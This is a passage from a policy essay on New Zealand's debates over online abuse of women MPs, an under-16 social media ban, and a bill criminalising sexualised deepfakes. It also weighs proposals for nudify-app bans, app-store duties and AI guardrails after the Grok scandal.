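She replies in *Polls and trolls* that freedom of expression is not absolute, and that an online space without rules can damage debate as much as censorship does. Women who stop posting because of rape threats have lost some of their freedom to speak, so leaving online spaces unregulated is not neutral. This is a good answer for threats, and a reasonable one for organised campaigns if prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly joined an attack, but it is less convincing for ordinary insults.

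Two of her proposals seem harder to defend. In the same article she calls for codes of conduct that ban candidates and parties from spreading false or misleading information. She says a good code would leave room for robust debate, but someone would have to rule on what is misleading during an election, and much of the country would distrust the ruling. The duty to challenge gender stereotypes goes beyond safety because it would require companies to promote a view, even if many people share it.

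### Can a small country enforce it?

Howell and Potgieter (2025), writing in *Policy Quarterly*, doubt that New Zealand could make such rules work. They note that three attempts to regulate hate speech and online content have faltered, partly because precise legal definitions are so hard to write. Most of the content comes from overseas, beyond the reach of New Zealand law. They also consider enforcing local standards impractical because the market is so small that a company could decide its five million people are not worth the trouble.

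An opinion piece in The Spinoff, *Banning teens from social media won't keep them safe. Regulating platforms might* (2025), answers that Britain and the EU have shown that regulation is possible where there is political will. But both are much bigger markets than New Zealand. A better reply might be that New Zealand could ask companies for roughly what they already do in Britain and Australia, which would cost them little extra. That would work less well for anything specific to New Zealand, such as abuse in te reo Māori.

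### The under-16 ban

In 2025 a National MP proposed barring under-16s from social media. In Science Media Centre's *Should we ban social media for under-16s?*, Mudgway called the proposal "a misdirection". She said it would restrict young people's access without changing the platforms, and might push teenagers towards less visible and more harmful sites. She added that it provided for no regulator, so enforcement would depend on the government going to court.

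She was also worried about privacy, because platforms might check ages with face scans or identity documents. Eric Crampton, an economist at the New Zealand Initiative think tank, argues in *Social media ban won't just affect under-16s* (2025) that every adult would have to prove their age too. This would affect people with good reasons to stay anonymous, even if it might seem useful against those who abuse MPs.

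Samantha Marsh, a public health researcher at the University of Auckland who advises a group campaigning for the ban, disagrees with Mudgway in the same set of comments. She thinks companies that profit from holding children's attention are unlikely to reform, so waiting for safer platforms leaves children exposed. She also thinks a minimum age would make it easier for parents to say no. This is a reasonable case for a ban as a stopgap, if the ban works.

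In August 2026 the government announced an Online Safety Bill that combined an age limit for social media with a regulator. In Science Media Centre's *Bill to ban NZ kids from social media*, Mudgway welcomed the regulator as "long overdue" but remained doubtful about the ban. She cited Australia, where more than 80 per cent of 10- to 15-year-olds were still using social media three months after a similar ban began. Waatea News' *Ban the Kids or Regulate the Platforms?* gives the bill's full name as the Online Safety (Minimum Age and Child Safety Risk Assessment) Bill. As the name suggests, companies would have to assess risks to children, so the bill would probably do little for women MPs.

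## Sexualised deepfakes and the regulation of AI

In September 2025 Mudgway published an open letter on AI with Andrew Lensen, a senior lecturer in AI at Victoria University of Wellington, and Chris McGavin, who runs a consultancy with Lensen. They addressed it to Christopher Luxon and Chris Hipkins, the leaders of the two largest parties. The Spinoff's *Politicians are happy to use AI. Are they willing to regulate it?* (2025) quotes their main request, for "a bipartisan effort to produce risk management-based AI regulation", along with a national body to oversee AI. Under risk-based regulation, systems likely to cause more harm face stricter rules. In Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation*, McGavin gives the example of a spell checker, which would face few requirements compared with a facial recognition tool.

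More than twenty AI experts initially signed the letter. By November more than 500 people had signed, and by February 2026 the public list had passed 800 names, according to The Spinoff's *You can trace NZ's lack of AI regulation* (2026). The best-known politicians on the list are the Green Party co-leaders, Chlöe Swarbrick and Marama Davidson, so the letter had not yet produced much bipartisanship between National and Labour.

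In her own comments for the Science Media Centre, Mudgway discussed online gender-based violence. She mentioned nudify apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's X, which people had used to digitally undress women in public posts. She also cited internal documents showing that Meta had permitted its chatbots to flirt with children. She asked whether, when a chatbot sends a child something sexual, the perpetrator is the child who typed the prompt or the company that allowed the reply. There is no good answer in criminal law, because the chatbot is not a person, the child is the victim, and perhaps nobody at the company knew about the conversation.

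### One fake nude

Most of her writing on AI since then has been about sexualised deepfakes. "We are treating fakes differently to real images," she said in RNZ's *How would a move to criminalise pornographic deepfakes in New Zealand work?* (2025).

Suppose a man copies a photo of a colleague, dressed in a jumper and jeans, from her Instagram account. He runs it through a nudify app and sends the result to a group chat with five friends, and she hears about it a week later. Both are adults, which matters because New Zealand's censorship law already covers sexual images of children, including fake ones.

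The police could start with the harm offence in the Harmful Digital Communications Act, which covers fake pictures as well as real ones. But proving that a man who shared a deepfake intended to harm the woman in it would be as hard as proving intent for insults sent to MPs. He will say that it was a joke for his friends and that he never expected her to see it, which may well be true.

A prosecution would also need evidence of the victim's distress. Mudgway and Lensen object in *Sexualised deepfakes on X are a sign of things to come* that this shifts attention from the wrong to the victim's reaction. Tiffany Salmond, a New Zealand sports presenter who found deepfake videos of herself circulating, told RNZ that she was shocked at first but did not feel ashamed, and that the attempt to humiliate her had not worked. A defence lawyer could use that response to argue that she had not suffered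 the required distress.

The offence Parliament added in 2022 looks more promising. It covers sharing an "intimate visual recording" without consent, and the prosecutor does not have to prove that the sender intended or caused harm. But the definition of an intimate visual recording mainly covers someone who is undressed, or doing something sexual or private, in a place where she could reasonably expect privacy, whereas the colleague was fully dressed in a café.

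The Crimes Act has separate offences of making, possessing and publishing intimate visual recordings. They use nearly the same definition, so they fail to cover deepfakes for the same reason. Parliament wrote that definition in the early 2000s to deal with hidden cameras. Mudgway told the Science Media Centre that with a deepfake, "there is no such 'place' because it is not real".

Mudgway's reading of the statutes is right on the main point. The claim that the Crimes Act offences require a private place is slightly too broad, because they also cover pictures taken up or through someone's clothes, wherever the person is. But someone must still have pointed a camera at the person's body, so this does not help the colleague.

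The existing law can occasionally work. In November 2025, RNZ reported on what was believed to be New Zealand's first prosecution over a pornographic deepfake. The victim and her father had tracked down the perpetrator and got a confession, which few victims will manage to do. *Deepfake bill 'first step' in AI regulation* (Otago Daily Times, 2026) dates a successful prosecution to 2026. This is probably the same case, perhaps reported first at the charge and later at the conviction.

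So Mudgway is right to call the harm offence a difficult hurdle. Laura McClure, the ACT MP who has campaigned on the issue, was less careful when she told RNZ that victims had failed because the Act does not include deepfakes. The colleague could also ask the District Court to order the man to take the picture down, without having to prove what he intended, though Mudgway says little about this option.

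Netsafe received hundreds of complaints about sexual deepfakes in 2025, but the police do not record such offences separately, so it is hard to know how many cases fail because of the law. Some may have failed because the police did not pursue them.

### What the deepfakes bill would change

McClure's short *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill*, in the New Zealand Parliament, would extend both Acts' definition of an intimate visual recording to include one "created, synthesised, or altered" without the subject's knowledge or consent. The recording would have to *appear* to show her naked, in her underwear, or doing something sexual or private. The definition would not require a private place.

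The man in the example would then commit an offence by sending the picture, whatever he intended. Making it would also be an offence under the Crimes Act, with a maximum of three years in prison, even if he never showed it to anyone. The best reason to criminalise a picture that nobody else sees is probably that a realistic file, unlike a fantasy, can leak or be used to threaten someone.

In *NZ is criminalising sexualised deepfakes*, which she wrote in the week of the bill's first reading in May 2026, Mudgway urges Parliament to pass it. But the bill has some drafting problems that she does not discuss.

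Netsafe (2026) pointed out that the new wording covers only fakes made without the subject's knowledge or consent. Under the 2022 offence, a man who shares a real nude of his girlfriend can be guilty even if she agreed to pose for it. But if she let him make a fake nude and he posted it after they broke up, the new wording might not cover him. Netsafe wants the wording to apply "with or without" consent to the making of the image, which would fix this.

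The subject is anyone who "is, or appears to be" in the recording. In its submission to the select committee, *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (2026), the New Zealand Law Society asks who decides whether someone appears to be in it. A picture might look like a particular woman to her classmates but not to her close friends, and a jury would need to know whose impression counts. The problem is worst for images generated from a text prompt alone, since there is no original photo to point to.

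The Law Society is also worried that the bill could cover satire. For example, a picture of a politician in long woolly underpants, made to mock his plan to cut pensioners' heating payments, would fall within the literal wording because the definition includes people wearing only underwear, though the bill is plainly not intended for such images. The Law Society suggests a defence for material that is solely satire or political comment, which the defendant would have to prove.

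Another gap is that the bill covers only *visual* recordings, so a fake audio recording of a woman having sex would fall outside it. Mudgway includes audio when she explains what deepfakes are. In AWC's *Deepfake Digital Harm & Exploitation Bill*, a coalition also asks the committee to consider whether the bill could deal properly with threats to make or share a deepfake.

Other countries criminalise different conduct. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, explains that in England and Wales it is now a crime to create an intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask somebody else to. South Korea punishes even watching a sexual deepfake, with up to three years in prison. Australia's federal offence requires sharing and carries a maximum of six years in prison, or seven if the offender also made or altered the material.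 New Zealand's bill would therefore cover more conduct than Australia's federal law but carry lighter penalties.

### Grok and the companies

Grok caused an international scandal in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexualised pictures of women and girls from photos on X. Mudgway put the number of pictures at potentially three million. In their article that month, Mudgway and Lensen pointed out that users had already been able to undress women in photos with Grok the year before, and that a "spicy" option produced topless images without a detailed prompt.

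X initially did no more than limit Grok on the platform to paying subscribers. Then the British government announced plans to legislate against deepfake tools, Ofcom opened an investigation, and Musk promised Britain that he would block Grok from making sexualised deepfakes. Mudgway and Lensen expected the change to apply only to British users and noted that New Zealand's government had been silent.

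Mudgway and Lensen mainly argue that criminal law deals with the user after the harm has happened and leaves the company alone. X had built the tool into a huge platform and kept it available after months of news coverage about what people were doing with it. By then anyone could have foreseen the harm, so they think calling each picture an isolated misuse understates the company's responsibility.

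It seems fair to expect more of a company in X's position than of most toolmakers, provided that its duty depends on what it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Toolmakers are not usually responsible for what their customers do, and nobody prosecutes Adobe when someone uses Photoshop to put a colleague's face on a naked body. But doing that convincingly took skill and time, which must have limited how many of these images were made, and X removed that barrier. X also runs Grok on its own computers and can refuse a request when it comes in.

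Mudgway and Lensen also argue that sexualised deepfakes harm women beyond those they depict, because knowing that anyone could make one changes how women behave online. Salmond told RNZ that she had started second-guessing which photos to share. Other women plausibly do the same, though hers is only one account.

They consider two ways New Zealand might already hold X to account. One is the voluntary online safety code, but it has no standards for generative AI and does not require companies to assess an AI tool's risks before releasing it. X could therefore let Grok produce deepfakes and still technically comply.

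A victim could also complain to the Privacy Commissioner, whose guidance suggests that both the original photo and the deepfake could count as her personal information. This is more promising in principle because the complaint would be against the company. But an investigation can take years and compensation is usually small. The user, the platform and the AI developer can also each blame the others, though this is less of a problem with Grok, which belongs to the same business as X, than with an obscure app whose output somebody posts on Instagram.

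### Her proposals

Mudgway and Lensen want the law to require companies that deploy these tools to assess the risks, put effective guardrails in place and prevent predictable misuse. Four months later, Mudgway also called for a ban on nudify apps, stronger obligations for app stores and transparency about training data.

The ban on nudify apps is the easiest to defend, since an app whose only purpose is to undress people has little legitimate use. Mudgway says that Australia, Britain and the European Union are all moving towards one. But a ban would not have covered Grok, because it does many other things. Many nudify apps in the stores are also disguised as ordinary photo editors, so a regulator would have to look at what an app actually does.

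Duties on app stores would help with this. The Tech Transparency Project, whose investigation Mudgway cites, found dozens of nudify and face-swap apps in the Apple and Google stores, although both companies prohibit sexually explicit or degrading content. Apple and Google are much easier to find than an anonymous developer, and they already review apps. People could still use websites or run a model on their own computer, but many who make these pictures on impulse would probably not bother.

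Guardrails would matter most for general tools such as Grok. For example, a company could block requests to undress a person in an uploaded photo and test whether users can get around the block with different wording. Some would succeed, so the law would need to define how much failure is acceptable. Mudgway does not discuss this.

A stricter alternative would make companies liable for the harm however careful they had been. Victims would not have to show that the guardrails were inadequate, which is hard to do from outside the company. But no developer can block every harmful prompt, and some would respond by refusing to edit pictures of people at all. Mudgway's version, based on foreseeable risk, seems the better place to start.

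Training-data transparency is her weakest proposal for remedying deepfakes. She objects that companies train their systems on pictures of women and girls without their knowledge or consent. That is a serious privacy concern, but a model trained only on pictures of consenting adults could still be used to make fake nudes of someone who had not consented.

Several organisations made similar recommendations to the select committee. Mana Mokopuna, the children's commission, called for a ban on nudify apps and an online safety regulator in its *Submission to the Social Services and Community Select Committee* (2026). A separate parliamentary inquiry into online harm to young people also recommended a regulator, according to Biometric Update's *NZ Parliamentary Committee recommends age assurance for social media*.

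### The case for a light touch

The government has preferred to encourage the use of AI. It has a strategy for raising productivity and some guidance for businesses on responsible use, but hardly any law specifically about AI. In *New Zealand is falling behind on tech regulations*, MacManus (2026) reports that ministers have described the country as a "fast follower", meaning they would rather let Australia or similar countries move first.

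A reasonable argument for this is that laws on fraud, privacy and discrimination generally apply whether or not somebody used AI, and that a small country can avoid expensive mistakes by watching larger countries. Parliament can fill gaps as they appear, and the deepfakes bill is a good example. In Scoop's *Parliament Will Vote On ACT MP's Bill To Ban Deepfake Abuse*, McClure promoted it as "a simple tweak to existing laws" that would not create a new regulatory regime.

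Mudgway replies that Parliament has now done this three times, for hidden cameras, then revenge porn, then AI, and each time only after people had been hurt. The criticism is fair, though it is hard to write a law for a technology that nobody has seen yet. By July 2026 McClure had moved some way towards Mudgway's position. She told the select committee that the bill was a "first step" and that MPs should consider regulating AI.

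Joshua Yuvaraj, a senior lecturer in law at the University of Auckland, warned in the same Science Media Centre comments that companies may leave countries with strict rules for more permissive ones, much as they set up in low-tax countries. He signed the letter anyway, and thinks different uses of AI will probably need different kinds of regulation. His warning is a stronger objection to a general AI law than to Mudgway's proposals on deepfakes, because rules that made a nudify company leave New Zealand would have worked. A large company might withhold an image generator from such a small market, which would be a real loss to the people who use it for harmless things, but probably not a large one.

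Supporters of regulation make economic arguments too. Olivia Erdelyi, a colleague of Mudgway's at Canterbury, said legal uncertainty was already holding back the use of AI in New Zealand. Both sides may be partly right, since businesses dislike both unclear and expensive rules.

Ali Knott, a professor of AI at Victoria University of Wellington, also signed the letter but favours less regulation than Mudgway does. He supports a national oversight body, which could represent New Zealand in international talks and notice when an ordinary bill has become a bill about AI. His example is a bill to make Google bargain with news companies, which matters much more now that Google puts AI summaries of the news above its search results. But he does not think New Zealand needs its own AI Act that tries to govern how multinational companies develop their systems. He would leave that to groups of countries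 and have New Zealand legislate on how people and companies use AI within its borders.

Mudgway's proposed nudify-app ban and duties on app stores fit Knott's approach because they concern what companies offer to New Zealanders. Her proposal for training-data transparency concerns development, where New Zealand could achieve little alone. The guardrails she proposes are somewhere in between, but Musk's promise to Britain suggests that a company can change what its chatbot does for users in one country without rebuilding it.

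### Australia

Australia has gone further than New Zealand on most of this. Its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, dates from 2015 and gained greater powers in 2021 to order platforms to remove abusive material. MacManus reports the commissioner's claim that several commonly used nudify apps have become unavailable there since the 2024 deepfake law. The claim is encouraging, but it comes from the regulator itself, and such apps can reappear under new names.

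In November 2026 the Australian Senate's Environment and Communications Legislation Committee reported on a bill that would go beyond removing material after a complaint. Its report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), covers a duty of care for online services, risk assessments, protections for children and complaints procedures. The bill is close to what Mudgway and Lensen asked for in January. In the case of the colleague in the café, it would have required an online service to consider the risk before the man made the picture.

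### The bill and the election

All parties supported the deepfakes bill at its first reading in May 2026. The select committee took public submissions until June, heard from McClure in July and had until 19 November to report, according to the bill's progress page, *Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill* (New Zealand Parliament, 2026).

The committee was still considering the bill in late September. Parliament dissolved on 1 October for the election, according to Reuters' *New Zealand Parliament dissolved ahead of tight November vote* (2026), and the bill lapsed along with all other unfinished parliamentary business. The new House can reinstate it by resolution, according to DPMC's *Management of Parliamentary Business after the Dissolution of Parliament* (2023), guidance issued to ministers before the previous election. Until the House reinstates and passes the bill, the man in the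 example can still rely on the fact that his colleague was never really naked.

The election on 7 November did not settle who will govern. The outgoing coalition won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority, according to Associated Press' *Deadlocked final result in New Zealand's election* (2026). It needs the support of Opportunity, a centrist party new to Parliament. Writing on 30 November in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, Oliver (2026) thought a government was unlikely to form before the new year.

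The new House will probably reinstate the deepfakes bill whoever governs, since no party opposed it. Regulation of the companies is much less certain. The government's August 2026 bill on social media would have created a regulator, but ACT and New Zealand First withdrew their support for it, and National may need both parties again.
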